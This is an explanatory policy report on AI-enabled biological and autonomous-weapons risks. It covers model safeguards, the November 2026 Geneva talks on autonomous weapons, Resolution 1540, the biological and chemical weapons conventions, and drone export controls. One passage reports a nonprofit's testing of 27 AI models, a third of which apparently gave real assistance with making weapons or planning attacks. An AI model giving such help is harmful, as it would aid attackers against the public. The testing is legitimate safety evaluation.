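Company leaders continue to warn that it will narrow. In an essay quoted in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, wrote that "renting a powerful AI gives intelligence to malicious (but otherwise average) people". He fears that if many such people had an easy way to kill millions, one of them would eventually use it. In June 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned that some AI systems now outperformed virologists with doctorates on questions about highly technical laboratory procedures.

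Amodei's argument depends on the work becoming easy. If it did, even a tiny share of the population would be a serious danger, and the past record of few attacks would offer little protection. The laboratory trial suggests the work was not easy in 2025. Transformer adds that no AI-enabled biological attack has happened, so informed people can disagree about how worried to be.

Independent specialists have generally been more cautious than the executives. Vogel, in *AI and bio threat assessments*, accepts that AI could help someone develop biological weapons but considers this a distant possibility. Daniel Byman and V.S. Subrahmanian expect AI to strengthen existing trends in terrorism more than create new forms of it, according to HSToday's *Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Terrorism by Expanding Existing Threats*, which covers their July 2026 study. This expectation fits what former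 Boko Haram members described.

In 2025 several of the companies nevertheless released models with extra safeguards because their own tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Anthropic did so in May with Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI in July with ChatGPT agent. The safeguards include monitoring for misuse and filters that block dangerous answers. Adding them was a precaution and does not prove that the models could have given a novice effective help.

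In the laboratory trial, the LLMs ran without such filters and still gave participants only a little help. An ordinary user of a well-protected model should therefore get even less.

But safeguards vary between companies. In July 2026 the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism published the results of questioning 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction. It judged that 15 of them gave information beyond what was publicly available and that a third gave "real assistance" with making a weapon or planning an attack. The group assessed what the models wrote, and the trial suggests that a beginner with useful text may still fail in the laboratory. But the results show that safeguards at a few leading companies won't be enough if other developers don't adopt them.

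## The November 2026 Geneva decision on autonomous weapons

Treaties bind only the states that join them, just as voluntary safeguards bind only the few AI companies that adopt them. In November 2026 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) met in Geneva to decide whether to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Most wanted to, but in the early hours of 21 November the members agreed instead to spend two more years developing an international "instrument", a diplomatic term for any agreed document. They left open whether it will be legally binding.

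### How the CCW works

The CCW has 128 member states. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, five so far, and each binds only the states that join it. One, adopted in 1995, bans lasers designed to blind people and is often cited as a case of states banning a weapon before anyone had used it. By May 2026, 111 states had joined that protocol, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (*自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く*, 2026).

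CCW members decide by consensus, so in practice a single state can block a proposal without persuading any others. If it keeps objecting, the proposal's supporters must either weaken the text until that state accepts it or end up with no agreement.

One argument for deciding by consensus is that it keeps the states with the most advanced technology in the talks. Japan argued in 2024 that rules on these weapons will be effective only if those states take part. But consensus also lets them block any rule they expect to find inconvenient.

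The UN General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on CCW members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. But the General Assembly can't start negotiations inside the CCW, where either Russia or the United States could block them alone.

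### From 2023 to the Review Conference

CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons for about 13 years. In 2023 they asked a Group of Governmental Experts, open to all members, to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording, quoted by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2025), allowed for anything from a treaty to voluntary guidelines.

The Netherlands chaired the group and revised a draft from one session to the next. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was good enough to start negotiations. A year later more than 70 states held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

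The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026. It describes a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator stepping in. This definition excludes weapons whose users choose the specific target and the time of the attack, so it would not cover most semi-autonomous drones. The report calls on states to keep these weapons under responsible human command and to limit the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of an operation. It also calls on them to be able to stop a weapon where feasible, and says that people cannot transfer responsibility to a machine.

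In a paper for the conference, the Red Cross (ICRC) wrote that the experts had not agreed on any prohibitions or restrictions and had mostly restated general principles of the laws of war. A ban on weapons that behave unpredictably had wide support but did not make it into the final text.

That left the decision to the Seventh Review Conference, which few governments seem to have wanted to run. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* (2025) described the difficulty of finding a president as unsurprising, because some states had stalled earlier meetings by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. The Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni eventually took the job.

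### The week in Geneva

On the first day, Monday 16 November, Russia blocked the agenda. *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) reports that Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, attributed this to a dispute over the European Union's right to speak. The members never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. They talked informally all week and could not formally review how the convention was working, which is the purpose of a review conference.

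*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what happened to the text. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that wants a treaty, and some of his account of the closed meetings is second-hand. He reports that a clear majority supported a proposal at the start of the week to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had bracketed all its main provisions as disputed. On Friday the "protocol" became a "framework protocol", which nobody seemed able to define, and later an instrument with both binding and non-binding parts.

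In the text on the screen at about 2 a.m. on Saturday, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. By 3.30 a.m. "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the text no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

Thöni later confirmed part of this, telling the news agency AFP that some countries had objected to the word "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate". Rauf, who does not work for a campaign group, also said the members had dropped "prohibitions and restrictions" at Russia's insistence.

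### What the members decided

In the final document, CCW/CONF.VII/11, the members give the Group of Governmental Experts the new task of developing, by consensus, an instrument that sets out how the laws of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should put those laws into practice. The group will also consider whether the law needs to be codified or developed further, and recommend what legal form the instrument should take, including whether states should adopt it as a binding protocol.

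The group will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027, and report to the CCW's members in 2028. The figure of "128 countries" in reports of the agreement is the number of CCW members, not a count of the delegations present.

The decision took something from each side, as a comparison with the main proposals shows.

| Proposal | What states would produce | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
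| United States | A non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states led by no single country | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Final decision | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

News organisations described this outcome in opposite ways. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reported that efforts to set firm rules "ran aground". In *Killer robots*, Foulkes (2026) reported for the American broadcaster NPR that the talks had fallen short of hopes for binding rules. But *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), an AFP story published by The New Indian Express, reported that countries had agreed to open a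 path towards an international agreement. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that people could see the glass as half full or half empty.

Both descriptions are defensible because they use different baselines. Most states came to Geneva to launch treaty negotiations and failed to do so. But the new mandate is to produce a document, whereas the previous one was to produce only the elements of one. The previous mandate also ran only to 2026, so without a decision the expert talks would have had no agreed basis for continuing.

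The next session already has a date, so the talks did not collapse. The 2028 deadline is for a report, not for regulation, though The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* could suggest otherwise. Even if the report recommends a protocol, states would still have to adopt it and then join it one by one.

The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" is probably less important than the attention it got suggests. Under either word, diplomats would have to negotiate every line of the document, and Russia would have kept its veto. The loss of "prohibitions and restrictions" seems more serious, because the group could now complete its task with a document that only explains existing law.

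### Why Russia and the United States objected

The final document doesn't record who objected to what, or why, so explanations of Russia's position come largely from others. Løvold heard that the head of Russia's delegation said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. The Associated Press reported that Russia, like the United States, wants more freedom to develop these weapons. The two explanations are compatible, and the second fits Ukrainian evidence that Russia has been testing autonomous drones on Zaporizhzhia.

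In a paper dated 4 November, the United States argued that a non-binding document would be easier to revise as technology and military practice change, and that states could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions, used properly, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits.

The argument about speed is weaker than it sounds, because the United States proposed to finish a first version of the voluntary document only at the end of 2029, at least a year after the majority's deadline for a draft protocol. Ratification would add time to a protocol, but the voluntary document can't protect anyone until it is written either. The argument about civilians is better, because a weapon that reliably recognised ambulances might spare people whom a frightened soldier would shoot. But this is a reason to permit some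 autonomous weapons, which most supporters of a treaty already accept, rather than to leave the others without binding rules.

Two EU diplomats told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). France suggested a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany supported an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. Russia took most of the blame because it objected most openly, which may have spared some of the other states from having to explain their positions.

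### The case for a binding treaty

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama made the most ambitious proposal, a year of negotiations on a new protocol. They argued that states should settle their remaining disagreements through negotiation rather than repeat the same discussion. "Technology is moving faster than diplomacy," Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer said.

Halfway through the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). A Reuters story in The Straits Times, *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), put the number at around 100. Both figures are lower than the 163 votes in New York, but many UN members do not belong to the CCW, and a vote for a resolution commits a government to very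 little.

A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that the treaty's supporters gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Meyer had said publicly on Friday that failing to reach a deal would be terrible for the world. Meyer may have believed this, but saying it also showed Russia that the other side would accept almost any text.

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations and leaves office at the end of the year. In a video message, he urged the delegates to move towards a legally binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", a phrase that was later dropped from the text. He argued that new technologies are changing warfare and creating new humanitarian, legal, ethical and security problems.

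Before the conference, Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that failure to act would leave civilians dangerously exposed to fast-moving military technology. Afterwards Verity Coyle, the group's deputy director for arms, called the outcome "disappointing" because it did not provide the urgent action needed to agree new rules. The ICRC had asked for binding rules within a year and called the result a missed opportunity, though it thought the large majority in favour of negotiations sent a strong signal.

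### Banning some weapons and restricting the rest

The main proposal, which the ICRC has done most to promote, is for states to prohibit autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably or target people. States would restrict all the others, for example by limiting what a weapon may attack, where and for how long. Few governments or campaigners now propose to ban every autonomous weapon.

Missile defences on warships would remain legal under this plan because they attack objects. The plan would ban the drones in *Slaughterbots* because they attack people, even if they recognised their victims accurately.

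The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to define. The ICRC objects to autonomous weapons in general because their users can't know exactly what they will strike. Applied strictly, that reasoning would make every autonomous weapon unpredictable, so all of them would be banned and none merely restricted. A treaty would have to state how much uncertainty is too much, and armies would be judging their own weapons with better test data than anyone else has.

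A ban on targeting people is clearer in principle, but it leaves a large gap because a drone that looks for trucks also kills their drivers. By the Ukrainian account, the drone in Zaporizhzhia was looking for something like a propane tank, so this ban would not have covered it. Limits on where such weapons may operate might have. If the petrol station had no military use, Russia had already broken the existing rule against attacking civilian property.

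The conference dropped the phrase "prohibitions and restrictions", but the two-part idea behind it remains. Thöni told AFP that the next two years should clarify which weapons the laws of war forbid and which are allowed but can be regulated. The group can therefore still discuss bans, although it has no instruction to produce any.

### Whether a treaty would affect non-state groups

Governments in Geneva focused mostly on armies, but some UN officials were concerned about a wider danger. Guterres asked states to prevent both the "use and spread" of autonomous weapons, and Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, warned that they could soon become widely accessible.

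A terrorist group can't join the CCW. The laws of war apply to rebels in a civil war, whether or not they have signed anything. But a group that deliberately kills civilians already breaks those laws and is unlikely to obey a more technical one. If a treaty affects such groups, it will do so by changing which weapons states make, keep and approve of.

Restricting production is the most promising way for a ban to keep these weapons from non-state groups. Stuart Russell argues that a ban would stop companies from openly making lethal drones in bulk, and a group that cannot buy a finished weapon has to build one. The CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is also a precedent for restricting transfers, since it bars members from transferring those weapons to any state or "non-State entity". A similar clause on autonomous weapons would apply to governments that arm friendly militias, and several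 groups have obtained their best drones this way.

But nothing in the new mandate requires such a clause, and the measures the experts endorsed in September mainly concern how armed forces operate the weapons. An army could follow all of them and still keep a large stockpile of autonomous drones. A treaty based on those measures might protect civilians from the army, but it would do little to stop anyone who stole or captured the drones from using them.

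If states gave up drones that target people, non-state groups would have fewer to seize when a base fell or a government collapsed. However, weapons whose use was only restricted would remain in storage, and a group that captured one might be able to change what its software looked for.

The argument about legitimacy is harder to test. Supporters hope a ban would stigmatise these weapons, so that governments would be embarrassed to supply them and armed groups that want recognition would avoid them. This is plausible for a movement that hopes to govern a country and deal with its neighbours, but much less so for the Islamic State, which advertised its drone attacks, or for a lone attacker who wants to frighten people.

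Critics reply that a treaty restrains only those who comply. Paul Scharre has made this point about terrorists who build crude weapons themselves. 日本時事新聞 applies it to states, arguing that if Russia, China and North Korea stay out of a protocol, Japan would accept limits that its neighbours do not.

The critics are right about home-made weapons, but their argument is less convincing for weapons that groups get from governments or arms companies, because the officials and manufacturers who would have to comply have more to lose than terrorists do. A two-part treaty would also still let its members use autonomous systems to shoot down drones, since those systems target machines, so members need not be defenceless against those who ignore the treaty.

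The bigger problem for supporters is which states would join. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 that UN experts reported in Libya is made, was among the countries said to have resisted binding rules. A protocol without Turkey, Russia, Israel and the United States would leave much of the supply of finished weapons outside its rules. It would still restrict the countries that joined, but a non-state group would mostly not expect to get an autonomous drone from them.

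The same problem applies to negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, which some supporters now prefer. Løvold argues that states serious about a treaty will have to pursue it there, where Russia would have no veto. Rauf thinks the most committed states are increasingly prepared to do this, and compares it with the Oslo Process, in which willing governments wrote the treaty banning cluster munitions. In his view, whether they go ahead depends on what the expert group achieves in 2027 and 2028.

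Such a treaty could be much stricter, because its members would not have to satisfy the states that want these weapons. At first it would have to rely almost entirely on stigma, since the main producers would probably not sign. A stricter treaty would not take effect much sooner, either. If good targeting software is circulating freely by the time any treaty takes effect, a group with ordinary commercial drones will not need a government or an arms company to supply it.

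## Rules meant to keep these weapons from non-state groups

Governments already have a duty to keep some weapons away from terrorists, whatever the Geneva talks produce by 2028. That duty is broad for chemical and biological weapons, and it applies whether a drone, a lorry or a person carries them. The rules on drones themselves are much looser and cover few of the small civilian models that armed groups use.

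### What Resolution 1540 requires

The main rule is UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which the Council adopted unanimously in April 2004 under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Chapter VII lets the Council impose obligations on every UN member, including states that have not joined the treaties on chemical and biological weapons.

The text in the NPT Briefing Book's *United Nations Security Council* (2026) prohibits states from supporting any non-state group that tries to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or their means of delivery. States must also pass and enforce laws that ban such groups from developing, acquiring or using them. The laws must cover attempts, accomplices and funders, so a court should be able to convict someone who paid for a biological plot that failed.

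Each state must also account for the materials, guard them, police its borders and regulate exports, with penalties for anyone who breaks the rules. Export controls must cover goods that only pass through a country, as well as the financing and transport of such trade.

In *Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)*, a commentary for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, the law professor Masahiko Asada explains that the resolution made controls a legal duty for every country. Groups of exporting countries had agreed on controls before 2004, but their rules were only guidelines. Each group had roughly 40 members, so a smuggler could use a port in a country that belonged to none of them.

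It does not deal with conventional weapons. A group that hangs grenades on camera drones is outside it, however many drones the group has.

### Whether a shop-bought drone is a "means of delivery"

*United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) defines means of delivery in a footnote as missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems that can deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and are "specially designed for such use". This definition covers a drone built to carry a biological weapon but not a camera drone sold in a shop, even one strong enough to lift such a weapon, because its maker designed it for something else.

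A civilian drone that a group has adapted is a harder case. A prosecutor could argue that the adaptation amounts to special design, and a defence lawyer could answer that changing a product is not the same as designing one. This dispute would seldom decide a trial, because states must outlaw the chemical or biological weapon separately. It matters more earlier, when a group has collected drones but has no agent to put on them, because the resolution probably doesn't apply to the drones at that stage.

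The narrow wording makes sense because almost any unmanned aircraft could carry something harmful, as the US Air Force acknowledged about Iraq's drones in 2002. If the rules covered every aircraft with that capability, states would have to control a film-maker's drone as though it were a missile.

Governments could go further by adding certain drone parts to their own control lists. The resolution also covers "related materials", which include equipment and technology on those lists that could be used to make such weapons or their means of delivery. But it only calls on states to develop the lists "when necessary".

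Some researchers think the resolution is out of date. Nicolini, in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems*, argues that it does not account for intangible, dual-use AI technologies. In *UNSCR 1540*, a notice from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, Mara Zarka and Sarah Case Lackner instead conclude from armed drones and other new technologies that states need to carry out the existing resolution better.

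Which of them is right depends on the payload. The resolution already forbids the most dangerous part of a drone carrying a biological weapon, so that threat calls for better enforcement. Enforcement would not help with targeting software on drones carrying ordinary explosives, because the resolution does not require states to control that software. Only an amendment like the one Kallenborn proposed for autonomous swarms would create that duty.

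### How well states have carried it out

By March 2026, 185 of the UN's 193 members had submitted a first report on the steps they had taken, and 157 had named an official contact, according to What's In Blue's *Non-Proliferation* (2026), a bulletin on the Security Council's work. These figures are encouraging, but they don't show whether governments enforce the laws they report.

Export laws are a better test. *1540er Issue #4* (2026), a newsletter from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), reports that six of the eleven members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) have passed national export control laws. The newsletter rightly presents this as progress, but the duty to pass such laws is 22 years old and the region is important to world trade.

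Asada attributes some of the delay to the resolution itself. It set no deadline, so in his view no state is technically in breach, however long it waits. This may go too far, since a duty without a date can also be read as applying at once, but a government without a deadline can easily put the work off. The resolution also calls for "appropriate" and "effective" controls without defining them. Asada notes that many developing countries have little experience of export control and would not know what law to write. The resolution also contains no list of goods, and customs officers can hardly stop a shipment without knowing what to look for.

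He suggests a simple remedy for the last problem, a new Security Council resolution that would make the exporting countries' lists binding on all states. The Council has already reproduced these lists in documents for its sanctions on North Korea. The resolution would help states that have no list of their own, but it would cover few small civilian drones because the lists were written for other goods.

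The Council's committee for the resolution has recently published its first technical guide to export controls, which states may use if they wish. The committee also helps governments plan. When Costa Rica worked on its national plan in April 2026, more than 40 people from nearly 20 ministries and institutions took part.

In March 2026 the committee had only six of its nine experts. It also had no chair, because Council members were still negotiating over who would lead each of their committees. The United States wants the experts to work with less supervision, while Russia insists that the committee direct them strictly. According to What's In Blue, the United States complained that the experts could not attend regional meetings because one Council member objected. A full review of how states are carrying out the resolution is due by December 2027.

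Private companies do some of the checking. The logistics company DHL, which operates in more than 220 countries and territories, told UN officials that it screens shipments, customers and suppliers, including against sanctions lists. Such checks may reach places where the government has little capacity, but they work only if someone has already identified the buyer as suspicious or the product as controlled.

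### The treaties that forbid the payload

The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention apply almost regardless of the vehicle used to deliver a weapon. In the text published by the OPCW, a chemical weapon can be a toxic chemical, a device specifically designed to release it, or equipment specifically designed for use with that device, "together or separately". A toxic chemical intended for an attack is therefore a chemical weapon even in its container, and it is illegal whether or not it is on a drone.

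The convention defines chemical weapons by purpose because industry needs many dangerous chemicals. It permits chemicals for farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons, and law enforcement, including riot control, provided the types and quantities are consistent with those purposes.

The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975. UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* lists 189 member states, which promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, or to help anyone else do so. The treaty also bans means of delivery designed to use biological agents for hostile purposes. Each member must take whatever national measures are necessary to prevent these activities on its territory. Although the treaty is between governments, terrorists can be imprisoned under the national laws it requires.

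Resolution 1540 strengthens both treaties by binding the few states that have not joined them and by being more explicit about what governments must do to stop non-state groups. At a training course for African officials in Uganda in March 2026, a UN official described the resolution as a complement to the chemical convention, which has its own system for checking states' compliance.

### What the biological convention lacks

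That system of checks is the biggest difference between the two treaties. Under the chemical convention, plants that make certain chemicals must report to their governments and accept OPCW inspections, according to *Information About the Convention*, a page from NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. The biological convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask the UN Security Council to investigate, but any of its five permanent members can veto the Council's decisions.

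On 7 December 2026, António Guterres told diplomats in Geneva that the Biological Weapons Convention has no way to verify compliance and no permanent body to assess new science. He warned that AI and biotechnology were making the means to develop biological weapons easier to obtain (The Brussels Times, *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, 2026).

His audience was a working group that has spent four years on ways to strengthen the convention. The group's creation in 2022 ended a 21-year deadlock, according to Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the conference that set it up. By late August 2026 the group had agreed on most of a draft report. But CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) shows that the part on verification was modest. Diplomats were still settling what future discussions of verification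 might cover, so even full agreement would not start inspections.

The group had one week left to finish. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* reports that the group's recommendations would go to a review conference in 2027 and might include a new mechanism to assess scientific advances. Bencini was optimistic in August, but he warned that without an agreement the process "risks imploding" and years of work might be lost. Some delegates had privately begun to wonder whether another forum would work better, such as the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons.

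Inspections would do less to stop terrorists than people alarmed by their absence suggest. Inspectors mainly visit sites that governments have declared, and a group working in secret would not declare its laboratory. Inspections would help indirectly by making it harder for states to hide programmes from which people or materials could leak. The anthrax letters of 2001 illustrate this danger. A mechanism for tracking new science may be more useful against small groups, because governments could use it to see when their national controls no longer match what people can do.

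### Controls on the drone

No comparable ban applies to drones, and none could, because most of their uses are lawful. Governments instead try to control who may buy or fly certain models.

| Rule | What it controls | Who must act | Why common civilian parts are hard to cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Technology Control Regime | Missiles and large or long-range drones, with their main parts | Member governments, when they license exports | Its members wrote it for much bigger machines |
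| Wassenaar Arrangement | Conventional weapons and listed dual-use goods | Member governments, through their national lists | A listing wide enough for ordinary cameras and computers would cover a huge civilian trade |
| National export rules | Listed goods and, in many countries, any goods the exporter knows are for a forbidden use | Exporters and customs officers | Sellers rarely know the final user, especially after a resale |
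| Registration and remote identification | Ownership and flights of complete drones | Owners, pilots and manufacturers | The rules do not apply to a part until it is in a drone |

The Missile Technology Control Regime, an informal agreement from 1987, applies its strictest controls to missiles and drones that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. FPV drones fall far below both thresholds. The regime is more relevant to the long-range drones that Iran supplied to the Houthis, but Iran is not a member. In the main recent change, the United States announced in September 2025 that it would review exports of large drones much as it reviews sales of crewed aircraft, which makes them easier to approve. This affects sales to governments and has little effect on what terrorists can buy in shops.

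The Wassenaar Arrangement is more relevant because it covers conventional weapons and dual-use goods. Its members agree on lists of controlled items, and each member applies the lists through its own law. Companies need a licence to export a listed item. The arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member, so Russia can block decisions, which is also the main weakness of the Geneva talks.

National rules matter most in practice because customs officers enforce their own country's law. The Nvidia computers in the Zaporizhzhia drones show the limits of these rules. A government could require a licence for every such computer, but it would then have to process applications from universities, robot makers and hobbyists to catch a very small number of dangerous buyers.

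Registration and remote identification rules differ in that they apply to use. In the United States, owners must register most drones, and the Federal Aviation Administration requires registered drones to broadcast their identity and location in flight. A duty to register won't stop anyone planning a murder, but the rules help police quickly identify the owners of drones that have strayed by mistake, which leaves officers more time for flights they can't explain. Such mistakes probably account for many of the illegal flights over stadiums.

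### Chertoff's proposal for export controls

*Perils of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Proliferation* (Chertoff, 2018) proposed using the Wassenaar Arrangement to keep autonomous weapons and their critical components from non-state groups. Chertoff wrote after the CCW talks of April 2018, where delegates discussed how states should use such weapons but hardly mentioned who else might get them. He thought terrorists were the greater danger, because a group that wants to frighten people may not care if a weapon kills the wrong people, whereas a professional army needs its weapons to be predictable.

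He chose the Wassenaar Arrangement because it already existed and a new agreement would take years. Its members were also used to telling each other about transfers they had approved or refused, and had shared advice on how to keep exports from being diverted.

Chertoff took seriously the worry that controls might damage civilian research. In 2013 Wassenaar's members tried to restrict surveillance software, but wrote the rule so broadly that it also covered tools that security researchers use against malware. They did not agree on a correction until December 2017. Chertoff concluded that the drafters should have defined their target better, and that military autonomous weapons would be easier to define because few states were developing them and few people had the expertise.

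That second claim looks weaker now, given the number of Ukrainian drone makers and the Molniya's origins in garages. Chertoff also suggested that the definition could include "near-autonomous" weapons, so that governments could monitor them too. This would cover a very large number of semi-autonomous drones, and the wider the definition, the more it risks repeating the mistake of 2013.

A new listing might also change less than he expected. Wassenaar's munitions list already covers unmanned aircraft designed or modified for military use, whether or not they choose their own targets, so the finished weapon usually needs an export licence already. His proposal would add most by covering components, which are also the hardest items to separate from civilian trade.

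The most important objection to export controls is that terrorists can adapt civilian products and so don't need to import weapons. Chertoff answered that instructions are not enough without tacit knowledge, the practical skill that Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers the main barrier to biological weapons. The drones that the Islamic State and Mexican cartels had adapted were crude. The Islamic State's chemical weapons drew on nearly two decades of work by Iraqi militants, and its hackers mostly got their tools from others because they were bad at making their own. Chertoff inferred that groups would look for finished autonomous weapons from others, which export controls could make harder to get.

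This is a good argument about finished weapons, since the Houthis and the fighters in Libya got their most advanced drones from outside. But governments supplied them, and a licence requirement only stops a company from selling if its government objects. The Kargu-2 reached Libya even though Turkey, where it is made, belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement.

Chertoff's argument about software is weaker now, because his evidence dates from before AI models could write working programs. A group may need less programming skill today, but it would still have to test the software on real aircraft, so his argument about practical skill partly holds.

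He made only a modest claim for the idea, comparing controls to "overlapping sieves" that each stop some buyers and raise the cost for the rest. By that standard, the proposal is worthwhile for complete weapons and specialised military parts. In 2022 Russell asked for rules that would also bind the makers and buyers of civilian drones, which this proposal could not do.

### Materials, drones or public places

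Governments with limited money and patience have to decide whether to concentrate on guarding dangerous biological materials, restricting drones and their parts, or protecting the places where an attack would do the most harm.

Controls on biological materials offer the most protection against the worst case, an attack that kills on a huge scale. A group could carry out a biological attack without a drone but not without an agent. Relatively few people have a lawful need for the most dangerous materials, and most of them work in institutions that already follow safety rules. Resolution 1540 and the Biological Weapons Convention also give every government a legal reason to act, so governments don't have to negotiate a new treaty first.

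Material controls still burden lawful users, because delays and refusals can hold back vaccine research, especially in poorer countries that import what they need. Members of the biological convention have promised one another the fullest possible exchange of equipment and materials for peaceful purposes. Restrictions on transfers were so contentious in the working group that they needed their own negotiators, who had settled only part of the text by late August. Material controls will also cover less of the danger if, as Guterres warned, new technology makes the means of developing these weapons easier to get, and they do nothing to stop a drone armed with a grenade.

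Restricting drones would address that more likely attack, but would impose a much greater burden for each attacker it stopped. GCSP's *Building Resilience against Terrorist Attacks Involving Uncrewed Aerial Systems* (2023) notes that drones are increasingly important for commerce, recreation and research. Requiring every buyer to have a licence would burden all of these users, and an attacker needs only one drone. Controls make more sense against the large numbers of drones that Russell fears most. Few private buyers have a reason to order hundreds of aircraft at once, so requiring manufacturers and dealers to report unusual bulk orders would affect very few of their customers.

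An advantage of protecting public places is that the protection does not depend on what a drone carries or who chose its target. The main issue is who has the legal authority to stop the drone. American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a stadium owner who disabled one could be committing a federal crime. In 2018 Congress gave the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security powers to act against threatening drones, and in December 2025 it extended such powers to trained state and local police. Before then, local police worried about a drone over a football match generally had to rely on federal officers being there.

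With wider powers, an officer may wrongly seize the drone of a journalist or a surveyor, and monitoring drone signals raises privacy questions, so the law needs to specify who may act, on what evidence and who reviews the decision. Governments also can't protect every street and market, and will have to choose which to cover. But the burden on lawful pilots is more limited than under a restriction on sales, because a temporary ban on flying over a match ends when the match does.
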